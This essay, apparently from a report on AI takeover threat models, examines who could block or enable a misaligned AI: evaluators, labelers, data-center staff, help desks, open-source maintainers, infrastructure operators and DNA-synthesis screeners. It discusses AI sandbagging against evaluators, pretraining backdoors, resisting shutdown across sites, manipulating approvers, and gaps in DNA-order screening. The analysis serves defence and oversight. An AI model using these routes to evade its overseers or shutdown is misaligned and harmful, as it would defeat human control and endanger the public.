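Deeper access improves the tests but gives the evaluator more to leak or misuse. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who can retrain a model and study its safety filters learns how to defeat them, and in an extreme case could use a version that never refuses to help with a cyberattack. They think leaks are unlikely and that companies can probably manage the danger. Evaluators can, for example, work through an interface that allows detailed tests without giving them the model's weights. An AI that deceived such an evaluator still couldn't obtain the weights through the interface.

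Evaluators may also control the environment in which a model runs. In that case, they can enable a model as well as block it. AISI's staff gave the July agents open internet access. Anthropic and Meta have reported that their models hacked real systems during tests, and SecurityWeek links these incidents to testing by one outside firm, Irregular. A list of the people with critical access to Anthropic's or Meta's models would have had to include another company's staff.

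Evaluators act as blockers, and they do the most damage when they miss a danger. A thief who steals a model has to find computers to run it on, and the developer may discover the theft. But a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will run it on its own computers, offer it to customers and perhaps give it permissions inside the company. Nobody has a reason to investigate, because a report that found no danger looks the same whether or not the model is dangerous.

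Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new models have a certain dangerous ability, and that a sound evaluation detects it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Of every 100 models, 92 pass and 2 of those are dangerous, so a model that passes has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose the evaluation detects nothing, because the model hid its ability or talked the evaluator out of a suspicious result. Every model passes, and each still has a 10% chance of being dangerous. An executive who trusts the evaluation report will think the risk is 2.2%, less than a quarter of the actual risk.

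One failed evaluator does less harm if someone else repeats the work. With two independent evaluations of the same quality, a model that passes both has a 0.4% chance of being dangerous. If one of the two evaluators has failed, the chance is 2.2%, compared with 10% if there were no second evaluation. But the second evaluation helps much less if both teams use the same AI system to write their tests and grade the answers, since a single flaw in that system could mislead both.

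Outside evaluators mostly lack the power to stop a release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation for the most advanced AI companies. It would require outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

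Evaluators inside a lab could presumably observe a model while staff are already using it internally, which a brief test before release does not allow, and they would have far longer than a week to do so. If they could take their findings to an authority able to block training, a single executive would have less power to ignore them. They would also be more valuable targets for an AI, because someone who works in the building and whose objection can halt a training run has much more leverage than someone who sends queries from outside and writes a report.

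People placed inside a company may still miss what matters. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Auditors who can't yet rule out deception by a company's managers probably can't rule out deception by its AI systems either. The proposal also calls for disclosure of financial ties and for waiting periods when people move between auditing and the industry. These rules address conflicts of interest, but an honest evaluator without such conflicts can still be wrong about a model.

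### Data labelers

Data labelers often work for outside contractors and may never have an account on the developer's systems, but they influence the model through the data they produce. A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web (pretraining), then adjusts its behavior with much smaller sets of selected material (fine-tuning). Labelers write example answers for the model to imitate, and they also compare or grade answers the model has produced. The developer commonly trains a second model to predict these judgments and rewards the first model for answers the second scores highly.

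Tainted data can enter at each of these stages. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) sorts published attacks partly by stage, including pretraining, fine-tuning and training on human feedback. A labeler enables harm by submitting a bad example and helps prevent it by marking a dishonest answer as bad. Graders are also unusually exposed to the AI because their job is to read what it writes. If a model produced persuasive wrong answers, they would reach the people who are supposed to correct it.

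The best-known evidence on how little tainted data is enough concerns documents, not labels. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, deliberately corrupted the pretraining data of their own models. They wanted to implant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They chose a harmless one, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

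The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Larger models received proportionally more ordinary text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by the trigger and then gibberish. One hundred documents did not produce the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

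Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, and that larger training sets would therefore be safer. The pattern also held when the researchers fine-tuned two existing models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. With Llama, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests.

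Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviors, such as producing gibberish, which are far from anything useful for a takeover. A backdoor that made an agent sabotage a particular kind of task might need many more examples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later safety training that commercial models go through. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Their largest model was small by commercial standards. The study shows that a large training set does not by itself dilute an attack, but it does not show that 250 documents could corrupt a leading company's model.

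The figure also doesn't transfer directly to labelers. Anyone can put a document on the web, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia. A paid labeler has a contract and usually an account that records each submission, so a developer that becomes suspicious can find and remove that labeler's work. A labeler who only chooses between two answers also can't insert a trigger, because someone else supplied the text.

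Labelers who write examples are closer to the attacker in the study. At twenty examples a day, one person could write 250 in less than three weeks. Those examples would enter a much smaller dataset than the web, at a stage that shapes the model's behavior more directly. Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who supply such data, but add that how feasible this is in practice is less well studied.

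For grades, the standard protection is to ask several people the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose each item has a right and a wrong label, and an honest labeler picks the wrong one 10% of the time. One labeler in the group, whom an AI has deceived or bribed, always picks the wrong one. In a group of three, the majority is then wrong whenever at least one of the two honest labelers makes a mistake, which happens with a probability of

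1 − 0.9² = 19%

The same reasoning gives the other figures.

| Labelers per item | Wrong labels if all are honest | Wrong labels if one always votes wrongly | Wrong labels that person adds per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 900 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 19% | 162 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.2% | 44 |

The last column shows how leverage falls, measured by the number of bad examples because that seems to matter more than their share. The vote also takes away the bad labeler's control over which items end up wrong. In a group of three, an item gets the wrong label only if an honest colleague also errs on it. If the bad labeler were trying to teach the model one particular response, about four-fifths of the labels on the relevant items would still train it toward the opposite.

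This protection depends on each labeler judging independently. If everyone in a group asks the same AI system which answer is better and accepts its choice, their labels in effect reflect a single judgment.

Voting among labelers doesn't help with written examples, because each example has only one author. Another person has to read them before they go into training. Voting also can't catch a mistake in the labeling guidelines. Whoever writes the guidelines decides what counts as a good answer, and if an AI persuaded that person to reward the wrong thing, every honest labeler would follow the guidelines and their votes would agree.

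## Cloud operators, help desks, software maintainers and infrastructure staff

In an AI takeover that relied mainly on cyberattacks, unlike labelers and evaluators, many of the people with leverage would not work on AI models. They might work for a cloud company or a contractor, or maintain public software without pay. Those who operate electricity, telephone and water networks might have nothing to do with AI.

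### Cloud and data-center staff

An engineer with permission to read a model's weights can copy them. A data center technician lacks that permission but can handle the machines that store the weights, for example by removing a drive or cutting the power. A cloud administrator can remotely start and stop thousands of machines, update their firmware and decide whose work runs on them. The technician and the administrator often work for another company, so the AI developer's list of people with access to the weights may omit them.

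How much these staff could steal depends largely on encryption. An encrypted drive is useless to a thief without the key. Encryption protects less well against administrators, because a machine normally has to decrypt a model's weights to use them, and whoever controls the machine may be able to read its memory. One remedy is confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even from the people who run the machine. The US standards agency, NIST, discusses it in a draft on AI data centers, which the law firm Wiley Rein summarizes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

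| Person | Could they obtain a usable copy of the weights? | Could they stop the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer authorized to read the weights | Yes | Only with control over the machines or the program running the model |
| Cloud administrator | Possibly, unless the hardware keeps the weights hidden | Yes, on every machine they manage |
| Data-center technician | Probably not, if the drives are encrypted | Yes, on machines they can physically reach |

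The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) identifies two places where access is especially concentrated: the management network and checkpoint storage. Administrators control the machines through the management network, so an intruder there can spread across a whole cluster. Checkpoints are portable copies of the model that a long training run saves so that it can restart after a failure, and existing security standards do not adequately cover who may access them. An employee who looks after backups could therefore have as much access to an unfinished model as a senior researcher. Unless the company requires a second person's approval, that employee alone may be the minimal set of people needed to copy a checkpoint.

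Data-center staff, even those with little chance of stealing a model, may also be the last people able to switch an AI off. If a misaligned AI had taken over its developer's accounts, or persuaded the developer's staff to leave it running, someone at the data center could still disconnect the power or the network without a working login or the developer's cooperation.

Using that power could be difficult. Cloud companies often don't know what a customer's machines are computing, so someone would have to tell the staff which ones to stop. NIST's draft describes software that works around faulty hardware to keep a job going. Such software might treat a few disconnected machines as an ordinary fault and move the AI's work elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the value of lost computing time also complicates decisions about containing an incident. An AI might only have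 to suggest to an operator that the alarm was probably false and that stopping an expensive training run could wait until morning, without convincing them that the AI was safe.

An AI trying to avoid shutdown is harder to stop if it runs in several places, because it survives if the staff at even one site hesitate too long. Suppose copies are running at five sites, and the staff at each have an independent 90% chance of shutting theirs down in time. The chance that all five succeed is only 59% (0.9^5).

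NIST's draft treats security in shared data centers as the joint responsibility of the operator, its customers and the model owners. It lists insider threats among the dangers but leaves personnel, buildings and power systems to a related initiative. Those areas matter most for an emergency shutdown. Shared responsibility could also delay a shutdown if each company expects another to give the order.

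### Microsoft's digital escorts

People who can't recognize a harmful action can make little use of their authority to stop it. In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department did not allow foreigners to handle the sensitive data on those systems, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, enter the commands. An engineer abroad would briefly describe a job and send the commands, and an escort would copy them into the government's system.

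Escorts could end and report a session they found suspicious, but many lacked the expertise to recognize suspicious activity. Insight Global, a contractor, advertised the job at a starting rate of $18 an hour, requiring a clearance but listing technical skills only as desirable. One of its escorts told ProPublica that its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with the engineers in China, and said, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

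On paper, a harmful change needed two people, the engineer and the escort. If the escort entered whatever the engineer sent, the engineer alone was enough. Federal guidance on supervising maintenance workers had called for escorts who were technically qualified as well as cleared, but Microsoft's scheme largely dropped the technical requirement. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the scheme said that an escort would not recognize a harmful program if it had an innocent name, but also thought that such a program could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

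Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts were trained, and that an internal review checked whether requests were safe. A former vice president also cited the logs of everything done on the system. These safeguards may have worked, and ProPublica found no proof that anyone had used the arrangement for an attack. It based its case against the escorts on interviews, some anonymous, and nobody appears to have measured how many harmful commands an escort would catch.

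Officials who might have objected knew little about the arrangement. The Defense Department's former chief information officer was surprised to learn of it, and ProPublica later found that a security plan Microsoft had submitted to the department did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft said in July that it had stopped using China-based engineers for the department's systems. ProPublica reported that in September the department banned the practice for all its cloud suppliers and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers. ProPublica also found that Microsoft had used a similar escort system on a cloud service for other agencies, including part of the Justice Department.

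An AI agent could take the foreign engineer's place in this arrangement. The agent would write the commands, and a trusted but less skilled person would still approve them. The Pentagon's ban would not prevent this, because it restricts where the engineers are but does not require their supervisors to understand the work.

### Help desks and customer support

Help desks restore lost access, so a worker who can reset someone's login can often substitute for that person. In the earlier example, the AI had a 3.0% chance of obtaining the weights through the three administrators. If 20 help-desk workers, each with the same 1% chance of yielding, can reset an administrator's login without further checks, then 23 people could supply the step and the chance of success rises to 20.6%. The help desk then accounts for most of the risk, even though its workers have not been given permission to read the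 weights.

In July 2020, hackers telephoned Twitter employees and claimed to be from the company's IT department. They persuaded four employees to hand over their login details, according to a summary of a state regulator's report (Cooley, 2020, *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report*). Some of the employees also provided the second confirmation that Twitter required at login. The hackers compromised 130 accounts, including those of politicians and business leaders with millions of followers, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck's summary of the same report. The hackers used the accounts to advertise a fraudulent Bitcoin offer.

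Other employees reported the calls, and Twitter cut off the hackers' access the same day, according to CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials*. The thieves made a little over $118,000, but what they controlled was far more valuable. The regulator noted that 71% of Americans on Twitter used it for news and warned that a similar attack could interfere with an election. The same access might have been far more useful to an AI trying to spread a false emergency announcement. Four people gave in to the hackers, who may not have needed all of them.

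The British retailer Marks & Spencer suffered a more expensive attack in April 2025. Its chairman told members of Parliament, in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), that the intruders got in through sophisticated impersonation and that a third party was involved. According to an analysis from King's College London, a contractor's support desk seems to have reset the password of an administrator account. The support desk worker would not have held a senior position in the retailer's hierarchy.

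The chairman said that 50,000 people worked on the company's systems and that an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them. That is a fair description of how many people could have let an attacker in, but it doesn't mean they all had equal leverage. A shop worker's login would probably have given an attacker much less access than an administrator's. The number of people who could grant or restore administrator access, including people on a contractor's payroll, matters more.

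Marks & Spencer discovered the intrusion two days after it began and shut down many of its own systems to contain it. More than half of its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack, but its online shop stopped trading, costing the company about £10 million in profit a week. It estimated the total loss at £300 million before insurance. The staff who shut the systems down used the same kind of blocking power as data-center workers who disconnect an AI, and the size of the loss helps explain why others might hesitate to do the same.

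British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over this attack and others on the retailers Co-op and Harrods. Krebs on Security's *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* (2025) links the attacks to a loose criminal group known for impersonating employees and contractors to help desks. The arrests don't prove guilt, but if people this young carried out the attacks, they presumably didn't need extraordinary skill. An AI that could hold a convincing conversation might try the same impersonation on many help desks at once.

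*Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reports that criminals obtained copies of customer records from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase by bribing overseas support agents rather than deceiving them. Some of the agents worked for a contractor, TaskUs, whose staff in India earned $500 to $700 a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* describes a court filing which claims that one agent recruited supervisors and received $200 per record. At that rate, three or four records would have been worth a month's pay.

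According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the support agents could see names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents, but could not see passwords or move customers' money. The data theft affected more than 69,000 customers. The limit on the agents' access protected the company's vaults, but criminals used the records to pose as Coinbase and persuade some customers to transfer money themselves. Access to information can therefore give workers leverage over a step they can't carry out, by making someone else easier to deceive.

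Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom, offered the same amount as a reward for catching the criminals, and promised to reimburse customers. It estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million. TaskUs laid off 226 people who had worked on the Coinbase account, although it said it had identified only two who took data. Even the lower estimate is about 95 times the combined annual pay of 226 people earning $700 a month. Indian police arrested a former agent in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

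Coinbase told customers in its *Notice of Data Breach* that its own monitoring had detected the improper access. The court filing alleges that the copying began in September 2024. If so, it continued for months before the company noticed. TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* reports that in a later case, a single contractor improperly viewed the records of about 30 customers before Coinbase detected it. The number may be smaller because monitoring had improved or because the contractor sought fewer records.

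These cases show that staff with low pay and low rank can have high leverage, but not that low pay is always why they are compromised. Wages matter when someone is weighing a bribe, as Coinbase's contractors were. The Twitter employees were deceived and gained nothing, and a higher salary would not have helped them recognize an impostor on the phone.

### Open-source maintainers

Software maintainers can have even more reach than support staff, and many are unpaid. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components. Small teams or single volunteers maintain some of the most widely used components, such as core-js, which has 32 million downloads a week. If one person can approve and publish a release, that person alone can put code on every machine that installs it.

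The best-documented attempt to exploit this targeted XZ Utils, a tool for compressing data. Nearly 30,000 packages for two popular versions of Linux used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). One volunteer had maintained it since 2009. On some systems, the program that lets administrators log in remotely also loaded part of XZ Utils. A backdoor in XZ Utils could therefore let an attacker into those computers without a password.

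*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows the operation from October 2021, when a contributor using the name "Jia Tan" submitted a harmless change and then went on to do useful work. In the spring of 2022, other accounts began complaining about slow progress and pressing for a new maintainer. These accounts were probably fake, since their email addresses appeared almost nowhere else online. The maintainer replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project, but was already giving Jia Tan a larger role.

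By the end of 2022 the newcomer could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. They added the backdoor in February 2024, after spending more than two years building trust, mostly by doing work the project needed. Reviewers checking each contribution for harmful code would have found little for most of that time, because most of the contributions seem to have been genuine.

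The operation also changed the minimal set of people whose approval the attacker needed. At first this set included the maintainer, but once the attacker could publish releases, nobody's approval was necessary. An AI could likewise earn a trusted role under a false identity instead of manipulating the person who holds it. A list of maintainers to protect would then include the AI itself.

A Microsoft database developer found the backdoor in late March 2024, about five weeks after its release, while investigating why remote logins were using too much computing power. Przymus and Durieux call the discovery a stroke of luck. The code had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, it was probably discovered before anyone could exploit it.

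Another programmer nearly defeated the attack without knowing about it. To make a different Linux component leaner, they proposed at the end of February that it stop loading the part of XZ Utils that held the backdoor. The component's project accepted the change in early March. Neither this programmer nor the Microsoft developer was formally responsible for XZ Utils, so a search of the XZ Utils project for roles that could block an attack would have missed both.

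The agent in the July 2026 incident tried similar tactics, but for only 34 hours. Przymus and Durieux warn that automation could make long operations like the XZ attack simpler and cheaper, and an AI could pursue many projects at once. But it would have to keep the same hidden purpose for years, and developers often replace their models within months. A model running from stolen weights on someone else's computers would not have that limit.

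### Grid, telecom and water operators

People who run essential services often have to act alone because waiting for approval would be dangerous. An electricity control-room operator can open or close switches at distant substations, tell power plants to change their output, and cut off some customers to save the rest of the network. Requiring a second person to approve every action would make sabotage harder, but the delay could also let a small fault grow into a large blackout.

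Automatic protection limits the damage one operator can do. Devices called relays monitor power lines and equipment, and disconnect them within a fraction of a second when they detect a fault. Other devices cut off groups of customers if demand is about to overwhelm supply. If an operator tried to overload a line, it would usually disconnect before it was destroyed. A lasting regional blackout would probably require mistakes or help from several control rooms, or a cyberattack on the protective devices.

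Protection does not always prevent blackouts, however. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after several lines in Ohio failed. A joint investigation by the two governments found that a software fault had disabled the alarms in a utility's control room for more than an hour, so its operators didn't realize how serious the situation was. As the failures spread, relays disconnected more lines to protect them, which put more strain on those that remained. The operators failed in their blocking role because the information on their screens was misleading, even though no attacker was involved. An AI that controlled those screens might be able to keep operators from acting without persuading them of anything.

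Water treatment is slower, which gives people more time to intervene. In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an intruder had used remote access to raise the lye setting for the town's water to more than 100 times its normal level. A plant operator saw the change and reversed it at once. Officials said that the water would have taken more than a day to reach homes and that sensors would have raised an alarm first. A former city manager later said that an employee had probably made the change by mistake. Either way, a single login was enough to make a dangerous change, which one attentive operator could then reverse.

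Staff at a mobile carrier can give someone access to other people's accounts, because they can move a customer's number to a different phone and many companies send login codes to that number. Krebs on Security's *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (2026) describes the theft of login details from carriers' employees. It also reports that two members of the group pleaded guilty to an August 2024 attack that crippled Transport for London, and admitted causing a risk of serious damage to human welfare. An AI could manipulate a carrier's support worker to get into the accounts of an engineer or official at another organization.

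Electricity companies in the United States already have to decide which of their workers hold critical access. CIP-004, a mandatory standard written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), sets rules for people with authorized electronic access, or authorized unescorted physical access, to the more important computer systems that run the grid. Failure or misuse of these systems could affect the grid within 15 minutes, and a companion standard rates them by how much depends on them.

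This definition applies regardless of job title or employer, so it includes a contractor who can enter a control center alone but not an executive without access. The company must confirm each person's identity, check seven years of criminal history, repeat the background check at least every seven years, and provide security training. Within 24 hours of someone leaving, it must remove their ability to enter alone or connect remotely.

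The definition is narrower than the access perimeter in two ways. It concerns authorized access, so it could miss a help-desk worker who isn't permitted to use a control system but can reset the login of someone who is. It also treats an escorted visitor as less of a risk than an unescorted one, which is reasonable only if the escort understands what the visitor is doing.

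## DNA-synthesis screeners and others who guard against weapons

Most of the people who could keep an AI from obtaining a biological weapon neither build AI nor run computer networks. Laboratories routinely order DNA online by sending a sequence as text to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls this step a critical point of control because it is where a digital design becomes biological material. A supplier's employees can refuse an order, a biosafety officer at the customer's institution can decline to approve the project, and laboratory workers can decline to use the DNA. The corresponding people for nuclear weapons are the custodians who guard, maintain and move them.

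### What happens to an order

Suppliers' procedures vary, but the guidance they receive has become fairly uniform. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four documents issued in 2024 by the US and British governments, the standards body ISO, and an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. All four call for suppliers to verify every customer's identity and to look harder at anyone who orders a "sequence of concern", meaning one that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent. Software and staff share this work.

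| Step | What software can do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Customer check | Compare names with government watchlists and confirm contact details | Whether a matching name belongs to the same person, and whether an oddity has an innocent explanation |
| Sequence check | Compare the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and flag matches | Usually nothing, unless the software raises a flag |
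| Review of a flagged order | Gather the customer's publications, permits and affiliation | Whether the customer and the stated purpose fit the order |
| Shipment or refusal | Release orders that have no flag | Whether to make, hold or refuse a flagged order |
| Record and report | Store the order and the screening result | Whether a remaining doubt is serious enough to report |

Most customers never order a sequence of concern, so most orders need little human attention. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, said in a report on KBIA, a Missouri radio station, that suppliers can automate most of the process. But when an order is close to a match, a highly paid employee has to work out who is ordering and whether they are allowed to order it.

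When an order is flagged, a reviewer has to judge whether the customer has a good reason to want the sequence, because researchers who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests often need DNA from dangerous organisms. Carter and colleagues report that customers often describe the intended use only as "research purposes". Even a detailed description can be hard to assess, since an expert in one pathogen may know little about another. At one workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to evaluate a set of flagged sequences and came away with a new appreciation of how hard the job is.

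The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva nonprofit, publishes order forms that let a supplier skip its own assessment of the planned use if a biosafety officer at the customer's institution has approved the work. The officer probably knows the laboratory and might notice that a colleague has been acting on bad advice. But this arrangement gives the officer much of the reviewer's leverage, and the officer may be short of time. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects new American rules to add enormously to these officers' work, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026).

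Nearly all flagged orders are presumably legitimate. If one in 10,000 were malicious (an invented figure), a reviewer who approved everything would be right 99.99% of the time and might never learn of the one mistake. A reviewer with that experience could be fairly easy to persuade that the next order is routine too.

The effect of an inattentive reviewer depends on what happens to a flagged order by default. If the order stays on hold until somebody approves it, a reviewer who does nothing blocks it, and an AI trying to get it shipped would need the reviewer to approve it. If the order ships unless somebody objects, the AI only needs the reviewer to do nothing. Holding an order for a few days is easy to undo, whereas a supplier may be unable to recall a shipment. But customers are used to fast delivery. Short pieces of DNA can arrive within 24 hours and gene-length ones in about a week,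 according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, which a competitor that doesn't screen may pick up.

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* identifies cost as a major barrier to wider screening, and cites an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that customers are legitimate. Suppliers therefore have a reason to give more of this work to AI. Reviewers who relied on an AI's summaries would presumably be easier to mislead, like the approvers in the earlier example.

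### Why a reviewer's leverage depends on other suppliers

A reviewer holds a blocking role, and refusing an order stops a weapon only if the customer can't get the same DNA elsewhere. Suppose there are ten suppliers, each independently catches 99% of dangerous orders, and a customer tries them all. The chance that at least one ships is

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

If an AI manipulated one reviewer into approving an order for dangerous DNA, the buyer's chance of getting it would rise to 100%, so each reviewer would have a great deal of leverage. But if one of the ten suppliers didn't screen orders at all, the chance would already be 100%, and manipulating a reviewer would add nothing.

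Better coverage therefore makes the reviewers more valuable targets. It is still worth having, because an attacker then has to deceive somebody instead of just placing an order. Reporting refusals also helps. If the first refusal led the authorities to warn the other suppliers or investigate the customer, the customer might get only one attempt, with a 1% chance of success.

Screening does not cover the whole market. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* cites a 2017 estimate that members of the industry consortium, who agree to screen, accounted for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. The estimate is old, and companies outside the consortium may also screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set goals for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers screen both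 orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the market only just met these goals, some suppliers would still not screen, which is presumably why Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave it unclear which suppliers those are.

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so the supplier's reviewer may have no part in the process. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new American rules will require these machines to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Much of the power to block a job then passes to the screening software and the people who maintain it. Wang reports Gronvall's concern that the rules apply only to new machines. They encourage manufacturers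 to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but do not require it.

### The 38-supplier test

Esvelt's team ran the best-known test of screening in practice. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that the test was meant to find out how well the country controls access to viruses that could cause a pandemic. With the FBI's approval, the team ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped DNA. DNA companies replied that the exercise was flawed, according to Science|Business' *EU urged to consider DNA order screening to prevent an engineered pandemic*.

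The test is strong evidence that screening as a whole did not stop these orders. Esvelt adds in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that screening failed even at companies that check what their customers order. The test is weaker evidence about reviewers, because a shipment alone doesn't show whether an employee approved the order or the software never flagged it for review. The result describes practices in October 2023, according to a news account posted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, and some suppliers may have improved since.

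The team bought fragments, and turning them into a virus would have taken skilled laboratory work. Esvelt told the senators that thousands of people could do that work, and that the 1918 virus might not cause a pandemic today. If he is right about the number of skilled people, an attacker does not need any particular laboratory worker, which makes it more important to control the material.

### The law in late 2026

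The White House issued a national screening policy on November 5, 2026, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers qualify only if they verify their customers and send orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, to a screening service verified by NIST. They must also report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

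It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and a supplier that sells only to them may still choose not to screen. Some orders also fall under older laws on dangerous pathogens and exports, whoever pays for them, but Carter and colleagues note that how those laws apply to DNA sequences isn't always clear. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

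GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* also argues that records deter misuse because investigators can trace an order to its source. Traceability would deter a person who fears prison, but it might have little effect on an AI, or on an unwitting helper who sees nothing wrong with the order.

American rules can influence suppliers abroad, because foreign companies want American customers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) estimate that the United States accounts for 30% to 40% of world purchases, and think that domestic regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. That second figure assumes rules that cover the whole American market, and the November policy does not cover all of it.

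The European Union had no law on purchases of synthetic DNA as of June 2026, according to Euronews (2026). The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. It would also cover benchtop DNA synthesizers, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Austrian legislators were still debating the proposal in October, as OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

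Britain relies on voluntary guidance from October 2024, and Mehta and Hopkins found no means of enforcing it comparable to the American threat to withdraw funding. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify who is placing each order and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

The main requirements in all three places concern customers, sequences and screening systems, and it is unclear whether any of them cover vetting the staff who review orders. The American policy uses "screener" to mean a service that checks orders, not an employee, and NIST will verify and test that service. Carter and colleagues list 27 customer-screening practices from the 2024 guidance, none of which addresses the backgrounds of the people who carry them out. Suppliers may vet their reviewers anyway, and NIST could address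 vetting in the detailed standards it has yet to write.

NIST will also maintain the list and the algorithm that determine which sequences count as concerning. A mistaken change to either could affect every verified service at once, so the few people who can make or approve such changes may have more leverage than any reviewer.

### Contract laboratories

Contract laboratories carry out experiments for paying clients. Their staff have the skills and equipment for a harmful step, but they can also ask what the work is for and refuse to do it. Many laboratories offer similar services, so a client refused by one technician may just go elsewhere unless the technician also reports the request. Some laboratories order DNA for their clients, so the 2024 guidance tells suppliers to find out whether the customer is the person who will use it.

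How closely anyone checks these workers depends on what they handle. The Federal Select Agent Program controls work with a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. The FBI assesses each person before they get access, and laboratories must keep assessing the suitability of staff who work with the highest-tier agents. Legis1 (2026) reports a Congressional Research Service finding that, beyond this program, the United States has no single federal law that enforces biosafety and biosecurity. A technician who works with unlisted material may therefore get only whatever check the employer chooses.

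Automation could leave fewer people in a position to object. If robots did the bench work, fewer technicians would see an experiment develop, and stopping it would depend more on the people who accept clients and approve their instructions.

### Nuclear custodians

Nuclear custodians have more leverage than DNA reviewers in one respect, because an attacker they turn away can't order a warhead from another supplier. The United States limits that leverage by giving few people access, watching them closely and never leaving one of them alone with a weapon.

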